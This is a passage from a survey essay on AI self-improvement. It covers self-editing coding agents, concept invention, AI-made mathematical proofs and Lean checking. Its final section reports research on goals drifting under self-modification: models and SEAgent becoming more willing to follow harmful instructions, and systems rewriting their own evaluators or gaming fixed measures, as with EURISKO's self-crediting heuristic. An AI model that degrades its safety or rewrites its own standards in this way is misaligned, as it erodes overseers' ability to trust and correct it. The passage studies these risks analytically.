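where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no offspring gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to try the neglected agent than the leader.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the system, using a smaller set of Polyglot tasks:

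| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance most, because one bad edit then handicapped every later agent. The archive is part of the search, so much of the gain depended on searching well. The third row is better evidence of self-improvement, since it suggests that improved agents also make better changes to themselves. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for either of the last two versions.

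The system learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best, which is more search. It also wrote tools for viewing part of a file and replacing specific text. These are new primitives, but they resemble the packaged operator that carries out three old steps at once. The original agent could already view part of a file by running a command, and its instructions gave an example. The new tools made such actions easier. It isn't clear how much the tools and the extra attempts each contributed, because none of the weaker versions separates their effects.

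The changes were at least partly general. A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the improved code. But the code the system evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, so some of those changes may have helped only the model used in the search.

### Changing the procedure that makes the changes

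In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that reads failure logs and suggests improvements, and they designed it for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made that step editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

The system worked on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. Over five runs, median accuracy on the papers rose from 0% to 71%, and the robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the meta agent couldn't change, the final results were 0% and 0.213. The gain in accuracy looks bigger than it was, because the first agent scored 0% for failing to put its answers in the required format.

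Zhang and colleagues then had the evolved meta agents build programs for an unfamiliar task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, their best graders reached a median accuracy of 63%, while those built by the original meta agent stayed at 0%. Transferring only the meta agent to the new task gave 62%, and transferring only the task agent gave 10%. The hyperagents had also written a tool for tracking performance across generations and a memory for storing lessons learned. In one note, they recorded that a paper reviewer was too harsh. In a later note, they recorded that the correction had gone too far, with 94% of papers now accepted.

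This is good evidence that a system can improve how it improves, and that the improvement carries over to other work, but weaker evidence that the system can reach higher performance as a result. When Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep revising themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The performance tracker did add a term to the program's vocabulary, an "improvement trend" calculated from recent scores, but it seems to have helped the hyperagents reach roughly the same performance sooner.

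### Changing without task scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed task scores from the loop. Its agent reads records of earlier sessions in which it edited itself, including what it tried, which commands failed and what it changed. It then edits a copy of its own code, and the copy runs the next session. Two lines of agents do this in parallel for ten generations and read each other's records. One is told to look for missing abilities, and the other to get better at changing course when something fails.

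The finished agents improved on average in all six combinations of model family and benchmark, but the gains varied. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks carried out by typing commands, the success rate with GPT models rose from 43.8% to 55.1% in the first line but only to 44.9% in the second. With DeepSeek models, it rose from 65.2% to 73.0% in the first line and 71.9% in the second, and the search cost $4.03.

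It is less certain that the records caused the gains. On 120 SWE-bench tasks, the DeepSeek agents averaged 86.7%, compared with 81.7% before the search. The average was 83.8% when agents couldn't read the records, and the same when the original agent made every edit. The difference of 2.9 percentage points amounts to only three or four tasks.

In the first two generations, the GPT agents added exact-text replacement and a way to view part of a file, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose starting agent they had largely inherited. By the last three generations, every listed addition helped them read their own session records, which makes sense because their only practice was editing themselves. This practice also helps with programming tasks because self-editing is programming, but there is little reason to expect it to help as much with chemistry.

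### Organon and its 21 tasks

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tackles the same kind of problem as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, but lets the agent revise how it searches. The agent can try up to 100 candidate programs per task. After each batch, it studies the results and may then change how it chooses parents, creates variants, measures results, stores lessons or instructs its helper agents. It can't change the official scorer or the limit of 100.

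Ahmed and colleagues tested Organon on 21 tasks against three other search systems with the same main language model and the same limit. Organon came first on all ten programming-contest problems, with an average score 20.5% higher than the best rival's. It also came first on three of four tasks in speeding up programs for graphics chips, but on only one of three mathematical constructions.

On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after Organon first revised itself. This doesn't establish that self-revision caused the improvement, because the first revision came after a median of only four candidates. With up to 96 candidates left to try, an ordinary search might also have made most of its progress after that point. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that controlled experiments are needed to isolate what individual revisions contribute.

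According to the records of each run, many revisions improved the search. On one contest problem, Organon found that combining two programs gained 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.5 for other changes, so it doubled the share of attempts that combined programs. On another, it found that a faulty rule had been keeping the five worst candidates.

At least one revision changed the representation. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Organon had been storing each solution as a program that constructs an arrangement, but these programs depended on timing and didn't reliably reproduce their best results. After a plateau of 17 attempts, it began storing the best arrangement as a list of numbers, and the sum rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353. This looks like a small version of the pattern psychologists describe, in which an impasse leads to a new representation.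 Two rival systems still did slightly better, at about 2.6360.

Organon also changed how it judged candidates. On one graphics task, where measured speeds varied by about 5% between runs, it began ranking programs by their average over several runs. The official scorer remained the same, so this was a better way of estimating a fixed standard. The systems compare as follows:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
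|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Candidate programs | Representation, objective and scorer |
| AlphaEvolve | Candidate programs and prompt instructions | Representation, objective and scorer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Model weights, tests, choice of parents and the step that suggests improvements |
| Hyperagents | All of the agent's code, including the procedure that makes changes | Model weights, tasks, scoring and choice of parents |
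| SelfSearch | All of the agent's code, guided by past sessions | Model weights, the loop that runs the model and the two search directions |
| Organon | Search policy, measurements, memory and helpers | Official scorer and number of candidates |

### The robot and the top shelf

These systems mostly worked on software, where an agent that can write code can usually write the fix. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a case where the agents couldn't. Coding agents spent 123 rounds over several weeks trying to improve a simulated kitchen robot that had to move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge. The agents could rewrite the robot's skills and request ready-made models for vision and planning.

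The agents had one clear success early on, when they gave the robot a way to look around. The condiments start out of view, and once the evaluator reported this correctly, the agents requested a model for choosing viewpoints and found a bug in it. Their later changes also kept passing tests, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

Wang proposes three conditions for improvements to build on one another:

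- Representability: the agent must receive evidence that shows the real cause of a failure. If the robot's arm stops short and the report says "no grasp contact", the agent will waste its time on the grip.
- Expressibility: a fix must exist within what the agent is allowed to change.
- Resolvability: the test must be able to tell a better change from a worse one.

Expressibility failed on the phrase "top shelf". One of the robot's vision models could find shelves but not tell which was the top one, and another gave vague answers that covered several shelves. The agents tried to compensate with rules about edges and recesses, and the skill grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts, it always fixed one of the two recorded failures and never the other. Yet an existing vision-language model, which interprets the words and the whole picture together, found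 the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The coding agents were also vision-language models and had seen pictures of the failures, but they could pass on what they understood to the robot only as code.

This supports Cao and Yang's claim that more search can't always make up for missing terms. But the evidence comes from one long run without a control group, and the missing piece didn't have to be invented. The agents' requests for a better model often got lost, and when suitable models arrived, the robot's code never called them. People made 113 repairs to the testing and record-keeping software, about two for every robot change that passed the tests.

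The length of the task was another obstacle. If every step has to succeed, then improving one step by Δp raises the success rate of the whole task by

Δp × (the success rates of all the other steps, multiplied together).

Suppose a task has 15 steps and 14 of them each work 70% of the time. Raising the remaining step's success rate from 50% to 80% adds 0.3 × 0.7¹⁴, or about 0.2 percentage points, to the success rate of the whole task. That is one extra success in roughly 490 attempts, which a test of a few runs would almost certainly miss. The agents did produce a better grasping skill that won its comparisons on new scenes, but there were still no successes on any task in the next five rounds.

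### Cao and Yang's conditions and ladder

Cao and Yang give two conditions for a useful primitive. Take a family of tasks and a fixed search budget. For each task, find the length of the shortest solution that the system can discover within the budget, and count it as infinite if the system finds none. A new primitive is useful if

1. the length of its definition plus the total length of the new solutions is less than the total length of the old ones, and
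2. it brings at least some tasks within the budget that were previously out of reach.

Suppose a system has ten operators and can try a billion sequences. It considers adding an operator that packages a pattern of three steps:

| Task | Times the pattern occurs | Old solution | New solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 steps | 4 steps |
| B | 1 | 7 steps | 5 steps |
| C | 2 | 8 steps | 4 steps |
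| D | 4 | Not found (12 steps would take up to 10¹² tries) | 4 steps |

The old solutions to tasks A to C take 21 steps in total. The new ones take 16, including 3 to define the operator, so the operator meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because the system can now solve task D in at most about 16,000 tries. With only task A, the operator would fail both conditions, because the new solution and the definition would take 7 steps instead of 6, and the system could already solve the task.

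The formula's first condition should apply only to tasks that the system can solve both before and after gaining the primitive, as in the example. If the system could not solve some task before, the old total is infinite, so the condition holds automatically as long as the system can now solve every task. If any task remains unsolved, the new total is infinite too and the condition fails, however useful the primitive is.

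Researchers could apply this test to the agents described above by deleting a tool that an agent has written and checking which tasks become harder or impossible within the same budget. Cao and Yang recommend a similar check to decide which primitives to keep. But the test requires a family of tasks chosen in advance, and Cao and Yang argue that the most important new concepts show their value on tasks that nobody could state before. This is the harder form of their verifier gap. In the easier form, people know what counts as success but have to wait for the result, as in a drug trial.

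They place systems on a ladder with four levels:

| Level | What the system does | Cao and Yang's examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Answers in fixed terms, without a loop for testing and improving | Standard chatbots |
| L1 | Improves its answers in a loop, with fixed terms and a fixed evaluator | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | Adds some terms of its own, but people supply the tasks and evaluator | DreamCoder, Stitch, automated research systems |
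| L3 | Invents terms, reuses them in different fields and revises its own standards | None |

By these definitions, agents that write and keep their own tools probably belong at L2. Cao and Yang mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, as a partial exception to the rule that evaluators stay fixed, because its evaluator changes along with the agent.

The top level is empty partly because researchers usually measure progress with a fixed test, and a system judged only by a fixed test can't qualify for L3, however inventive it is. The ladder is a reasonable way to classify systems, but it doesn't show that systems on the lower levels will stop improving. Showing that would take a long experiment comparing systems that can add new terms with systems that can only search harder.

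### Fast progress without an identified change of terms

The best argument against Cao and Yang is that AI is quickly getting better at AI research. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the abilities models need for this research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one of these abilities, judging which experiments are worth running. A model chooses experiments on one of eight machine-learning problems, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best expert on each problem. A model that matches that expert's result with half the computing scores 2.

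GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and have doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has grown more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. When further gains take much more computing, a slightly better result can correspond to a large gain in efficiency, so the slower growth doesn't necessarily mean that the models are running out of ideas.

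Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models to see whether new ideas explained the progress. The submissions tuned, combined or modified known methods, and none included a major component that was new to the literature. A check of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found no such component either. They attribute the progress to "shallow and moderate optimization" and warn that it may slow if further gains need deeper ideas.

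However, the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. They combined known methods in 72% of their submissions, tuned one in 20% and modified one in 8%. So a good deal of research seems to need no new primitives, at least at this scale. This seriously weakens any claim that AI research would quickly stall without them.

The trend doesn't show that the models kept the same representation. The classification is based on whether an idea is new to the literature, but a change of representation only has to be new to the solver. Someone who realises that the plus sign in a matchstick puzzle is two movable sticks has restructured the problem without discovering anything new to the world. The trend also spans models that companies trained separately, so it doesn't track one system improving itself, and the models' internal features may differ a great deal.

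TasteVal also bears on the verifier gap. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data used to check progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four problems these drops could be due to chance. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly used held-out training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Models can therefore build a substitute evaluator when they don't have the real one. But here they only had to guess a fixed scoring rule, which is easier than deciding what should count as success in a field that doesn't exist yet.

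## 2026: Tests of concept invention and the new mathematical proofs

Neither the models nor the human experts in TasteVal produced a major component that was new to the literature, so the benchmark can't show whether an AI system can invent a concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that neither humans nor machines can learn a concept they couldn't already express.

### Fodor's argument and Carey's reply

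Fodor was attacking Jean Piaget's theory that children pass through stages, each with a more powerful logic than the last. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) retells his argument. To learn a concept, a learner has to guess what it is and check the guess against experience. But the learner must state the guess in terms of concepts it already has, so it could express the new concept all along, and learning can't have made its logic more powerful.

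The developmental psychologist Susan Carey replied that people can use a symbol before they know what it means. Many children can recite the numbers up to ten but can't hand over five toys when asked for five. They learn what "one" means, then "two", "three" and "four", and after that they usually grasp the larger numbers without learning each one separately. In Carey's account, the recited words are placeholders. The child attaches experience to them, and they gradually acquire a meaning that the child couldn't have stated beforehand.

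Zero has a similar history. The Babylonians counted in sixties, so they wrote 61 as a one in the sixties column and a one in the units column. The number 3,601 is one 3,600, no sixties and one unit, so without a mark for the empty column it looks the same as 61. The Babylonians introduced such a mark but didn't treat it as a number. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta formally defined zero as a number in 628 AD, some 2,400 years after its Babylonian origins.

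Fodor's premise is hard to fault, but less follows from it than he thought. AM's programming language could express "same length" before Lenat ran the program, yet AM couldn't use the concept until it had found it. By Fodor's standard, a system that starts with a universal language has no more powerful concept left to learn. But his argument doesn't show whether a system with limited computing resources can find a concept, or how much work the concept saves.

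### A world without zero

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a language model could arrive at the concept of zero as a number. They trained models on sums and differences of two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They removed every problem that had a zero to the left of the equals sign or an answer of exactly zero, so the symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10 or 20. They then tested the models on problems like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

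The largest of the main models had 124 million weights, the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One version was trained only on arithmetic, and another was first trained on a large collection of web pages. Zeng and colleagues removed mathematics from these pages by converting most numerals into words and discarding any page that still contained symbols such as + or =, which left 45% of the documents. The remaining text could still have included the words "zero" and "nothing".

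No model learned to handle zero, whether or not it had been trained on text beforehand. Over 50,000 training steps, each model's accuracy on ordinary problems levelled off near its maximum, but its results on problems with zero didn't improve.

The models did learn from examples. When Zeng and colleagues included 64 problems with zero among the 10,000 training problems, the model trained beforehand on web pages solved more than 60% of the test problems. With 1,024, it solved more than 90%. More than 28,000 problems have a zero on the left, so 64 examples are far too few to learn each one separately. The model without prior training on web pages needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy (prior training reduced the number by an average of 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 56%).

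This result fits Carey's view that language helps people reach new concepts, but it supports her theory only weakly, because Zeng and colleagues don't know what the model learned from text. It may have learned something about "nothing", or just a general ability to process sequences of symbols.

The models probably didn't fail because zero is a special concept, either. When Zeng and colleagues removed each of the other digits in turn, the model did best with digits in the middle of the range. Nine was among the hardest, along with zero, though it is not a special concept. In a base-eight version, the hardest digits were zero and seven. The model's internal representation of a missing 4 or 5 resembled those of many other digits, while 0 and 9 had fewer close neighbours. This suggests that the model fills gaps between digits it has learned but has trouble going beyond either end.

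The task also combines two difficulties. A solver needs the idea of zero as a number to answer 3 − 3. To answer 2 + 6 + 0, it has to guess that "0", which it has seen only at the end of "10", now stands for that number. A person who had the idea might still guess wrong.

The failure is weak evidence about current systems. Two models with a billion weights also failed, but all the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning or greater scale might change the result. The experiment is hard to repeat with a leading commercial model, because such a model has been trained on many texts about zero. The billion-weight models had also been trained on text about zero, so Zeng and colleagues replaced the usual digits with unfamiliar symbols. This hid the numerals but did not remove the concept the models had already learned.

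### Models that stop at a date

Another way to keep the answer out of a model's training data is to use only old texts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. People often call this the Einstein test. Michael Hla has trained a model on text from before 1900, and another model, Talkie-1930, has a cutoff of 1930.

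The test is attractive because we know that general relativity was both new and useful. A model could also check its theory against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known since 1859 to drift slightly more than Newton's laws predict. But success would be hard to interpret. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into spacetime, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model that reached general relativity from there would have brought together existing concepts from different fields. That would be a great achievement, but it wouldn't show whether the model could have invented the geometry of curved spaces.

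Later knowledge can also leak into the training text. Libraries misdate books, and publishers add modern introductions to old ones. If one word in 10,000 came from a later date, a collection of ten billion words would contain a million words of later text, and a summary of relativity takes only a few hundred. Even a small amount could change the result. In the zero experiment, adding examples amounting to 0.64% of the training problems was enough to turn failure into a success rate above 60%. The people who write the prompts also know the answer and can give part of it away, for example by asking whether light bends near the sun. McCarthy had the same worry about translations of puzzles that contain hints.

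In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what AI has already done in physics. They sort discoveries into new solutions (such as the transistor), new laws (such as Kepler's) and new mathematical frameworks (such as calculus). They found AI examples of the first two, including protein folding and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but put a question mark in the space for an AI-made framework.

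Shalyt and colleagues attribute this partly to what people ask for. Many of the best-known AI systems in science predict weather or protein shapes extremely well without stating any law. They argue that such a system can't go through the kind of crisis that often precedes a new theory, because it has no explicit theory to find fault with, and people can only retrain it. In psychologists' terms, it never reaches an impasse. They also consider that AI systems may develop mathematics they can share with one another but not explain to people. An inventory of published discoveries would miss such concepts.

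### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, which solved many well-known open problems in mathematics. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game is like a set of clocks that have only hour hands, with a list of rules such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". It is called unique because once you set one clock in a rule, only one setting of the other satisfies it. If all the rules are compatible, you can set one clock to any hour and work out the rest. But if 1% of the rules are wrong, a chain of 300 rules has only about a 5% chance of containing no errors. The conjecture is roughly that, for clocks with many more hours, no fast method can distinguish lists in which 99% of the rules can hold together from lists in which at most 1% can (assuming P ≠ NP). The same is conjectured for percentages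 closer to 100 and 0.

To prove such a result, researchers translate a problem known to be hard into a list of clock rules. The translation encodes each possible answer as a much longer string, and the rules test whether a string is a proper encoding. Proper encodings must nearly always pass, and strings very different from them must usually fail.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 groups of papers from the release and identified the new part of this proof as a "latent alphabet gadget". It includes a decoder C that reads a short label from a long string x. If you add a label k to the string, the output has to change by exactly k:

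C(x + k) = C(x) + k.

The test adds random noise *a* to the string. This noise must hardly ever change the output, but any sufficiently rich set of linear tests, which only add up chosen bits, must detect it at least one time in eight.

No linear decoder can do all this. If C were linear, then C(x + a) would equal C(x) + C(a), so the noise a would change the output whenever C(a) wasn't zero. The bits of C(a) are a rich set of linear tests that would detect the noise at least one time in eight, so the output would change at least that often. The proof instead uses a decoder built from products such as x₂x₃, nested in several layers.

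Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has long worked on proving the conjecture, read the paper the night it came out. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, published her text messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). In them, she says that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help. These were first impressions, but Xie's literature search, which relied on an AI model, found nothing that matched the gadget.

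Much of the rest of the proof comes from earlier work. The noise has the properties needed to apply an existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra unchanged. The AI proof keeps the simpler test and changes the noise, whereas three other researchers in 2018 tried to overcome the same obstacle with more complicated tests, which they couldn't combine into a complete proof.

People working on related problems were also changing the encoding. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how Minzer and two colleagues heard rumours of OpenAI's proof in September and rushed to publish their own result, on games in which knowing one value can leave four possibilities for another. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) presents a "quadratic Grassmann encoding" as a first attempt, and then several variations.

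Khot had stated the conjecture long before, but OpenAI's staff apparently didn't ask the model to prove it. According to Xie, the model's reasoning summary shows that the prompt was about the limits of semidefinite programming, a standard method of approximation. The model worked on Khot's conjecture as a step towards an answer.

### Colouring the plane

Another proof from the release clearly shows the contrast between search and new terms. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed for every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven colours are enough. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey found 1,581 points that can't be coloured this way with four colours, so at least five are needed. Others, including Marijn Heule, who also worked on the chessboard proofs, used solvers to find smaller sets that also need five colours. Ruling out five colours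 in the same way would require finding a finite set of points that can't be coloured with five.

OpenAI's model proved that five colours are too few without finding such a set. Averages and densities can't be used on every colouring, because some are so irregular that their colours don't have well-defined areas. Mathematicians had studied colourings with well-defined areas separately, because these might need more colours. The new proof shows that the plane has a colouring with k colours exactly when it has one with k colours and well-defined areas in which almost no pairs of points one unit apart have the same colour. It then rules out five colours for this second kind of colouring.

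An older theorem implies that some finite set of points must require six colours, but nobody has found one. A change of terms therefore settled the question while the search in the original terms remained unfinished. It still isn't known whether that search was hopeless or only needed more time. For the mutilated chessboard, a theorem shows that solvers can't find a short proof in the original terms, but there is no similar result for the colouring problem or the Unique Games Conjecture. Moshkovitz still thinks the conjecture may have a proof that uses a more natural code.

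### Navier–Stokes and local smoothing

It is harder to say who contributed the ideas in OpenAI's best-known result, published on 8 September. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time.

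The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months beforehand couldn't have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach and the agents carried out an impressive search within it. If OpenAI is right, the agents may have found the approach themselves. The proof could be correct under either account, so its correctness is poor evidence about where new representations come from. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a great deal of AI help, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force.

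OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its computer-checked version to the following day. The result also settles other famous conjectures, including one about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had found those connections over several decades, so their work had already shown which problem to solve first.

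### What the proof checker decides

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean is about as reliable an evaluator as any AI system has, but it checks only whether a statement follows from its definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) includes an attempted Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The attempt looks right, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

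A person who knows Lean can spot that mistake in two lines. Checking becomes much harder when the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. The company Axiom produced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but finding out exactly what it proved requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem from them. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

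People need to understand the terms in a theorem's statement, because those terms determine what the system has achieved. They don't need to understand terms that appear only in the proof, because Lean can expand them into older ones, as with extended resolution. A system can therefore invent any number of internal terms without changing what counts as success.

For the same reason, the proofs can't refute Fodor. Lean's basic language could express the latent alphabet gadget before anybody had thought of it.

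### Search or new terms?

There is a good case that the proofs came from a vast search using concepts mathematicians already had. People had posed the famous problems and decided what would count as a solution. Xie found that the papers often apply an established theorem in a new setting. For example, a proof about prime factors uses a 2009 theorem about circuits. Some papers reconstruct earlier work without citing it. Xie found no new foundational theory or conjecture in the 38 groups, which is consistent with the question mark that Shalyt and colleagues left in July.

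The case for new representations rests on the ideas used in the proofs. The gadget and the link between the two kinds of colouring appear to meet McCarthy's definition of a creative solution, since Xie found neither in a provisional search of earlier work.

These readings are compatible, as the chessboard definitions were. The more important test for self-improvement is whether anyone uses the new term again, and Xie's survey contains two promising cases.

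In one, the model found two nonzero expressions that multiply to zero in a setting where Irving Kaplansky had conjectured this couldn't happen. The proof uses arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, so equal terms cancel in pairs. It treats the terms as points and links them so that connected points represent equal terms and every point has an odd number of links. Each link has two ends, so the link counts of all the points in a connected group add up to an even number. Because each count is odd, the group must contain an even number of points, and so all its terms cancel. The paper is dated 23 September, and another OpenAI paper, dated 4 October, adapts its techniques to a different conjecture of Kaplansky's.

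The other case comes from Xie's own work. An OpenAI paper proves that certain tasks need very large circuits if the circuits have only three layers of gates. Xie took a lemma from it and extended the result to circuits with any fixed number of layers D. The number of gates must be at least about

2^((n log n ÷ log log n)^(1/(D − 1))),

where n is the length of the input and constants in the exponent are left out.

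| Problem | New device | What it builds on | Later use in Xie's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Nonlinear decoder with matching noise | A theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra | None |
| Colouring the plane | Link between arbitrary and well-behaved colourings | Established methods for averages and densities | None |
| Kaplansky's zero divisors | Parity argument on a graph | Projective planes and random graphs | Adapted in another OpenAI paper |
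| Three-layer circuits | Lemma about simplifying formulas | Standard bounds for simplified formulas | Extended to any fixed number of layers |

Two cases within a few weeks are encouraging, but both stayed close to the original problem. Xie was also looking for lemmas to reuse and had AI help. Nothing in the survey shows that the model kept any of these devices. If it didn't, a later model would have to learn them from the papers. The work ranks no higher than L2 on Cao and Yang's ladder, because people supplied the problems and the checker.

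Mathematicians built on an earlier result more quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used ideas from a distant part of mathematics to disprove a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

### Solving and understanding

Reuse is also central to a complaint by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) contains their declaration that AI companies harm the subject by treating open problems as a benchmark. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the real aim, which is conceptual understanding.

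The medallists argue that famous problems were good measures of progress because anyone who solved one had usually found a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until students could learn it. A company that aims only to solve as many problems as possible can weaken this connection, because a search may find a solution that nobody can use for anything else. The medallists also argue that new ideas from AI won't fully become part of mathematics unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

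That last claim is the least certain. It is plausible for mathematics as people practise it, but an AI system might build on a concept that no person understands. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a related objection in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that already no one person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups.

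Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that human proofs are often messy at first too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of an early proof by Johan Håstad, then being unable to explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. He understood Håstad's proof only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different one. He never fully understood the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs by reading only small parts of them. Irit Dinur later found a better proof, and the Lean version of the Unique Games proof includes a PCP proof in her style.

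## 2025–2026: Evidence on whether goals survive self-modification

New terms inside a Lean proof can't change the theorem being proved, but an agent that edits its own memory, tools or weights has no similar guarantee that its goals will stay the same. Since 2025, researchers have measured how self-modification affects agents' safety and found that it often makes it worse. But few of these experiments can show whether new terms caused the decline.

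### Three routes from new terms to changed goals

Some harm can occur without new terms. Suppose a courier company pays drivers for each parcel they scan as delivered, and one driver discovers he can scan parcels without leaving the depot. He has found a flaw in a fixed measure, and "delivered" still means what it did before.

A change of representation could affect goals in three further ways:

- The terms of a goal could come to refer to something else. An ontological crisis is the extreme case, but a term can also drift while remaining usable, as "delivered" did when companies began leaving parcels in lockers.
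- People could lose track of a goal because they check it with an instrument fitted to the old representation, which misreads the new one.
- The system could revise its own evaluator. Ordinary optimisation can lead to this too, as it did with EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic. But a system with new concepts may also need new standards to judge them, which gives it more occasion to rewrite the old ones.

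To find out whether new terms caused a particular harm, a researcher needs more than a measurement before and after:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| The same agent, unable to modify itself | Self-modification caused the harm |
| An agent with as much extra search or training, but no new terms | The new terms caused it, rather than the optimisation |
| The modified agent with only its new terms removed | The harm depends on those terms |

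### Misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise while an agent improves itself, even when nobody is attacking it. The paper examined changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

To study changes to weights, they tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns from its attempts to solve them. Every model responded less safely to harmful requests after the training. When they repeated the training on two models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on increasingly hard tasks, stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal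 Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% after.

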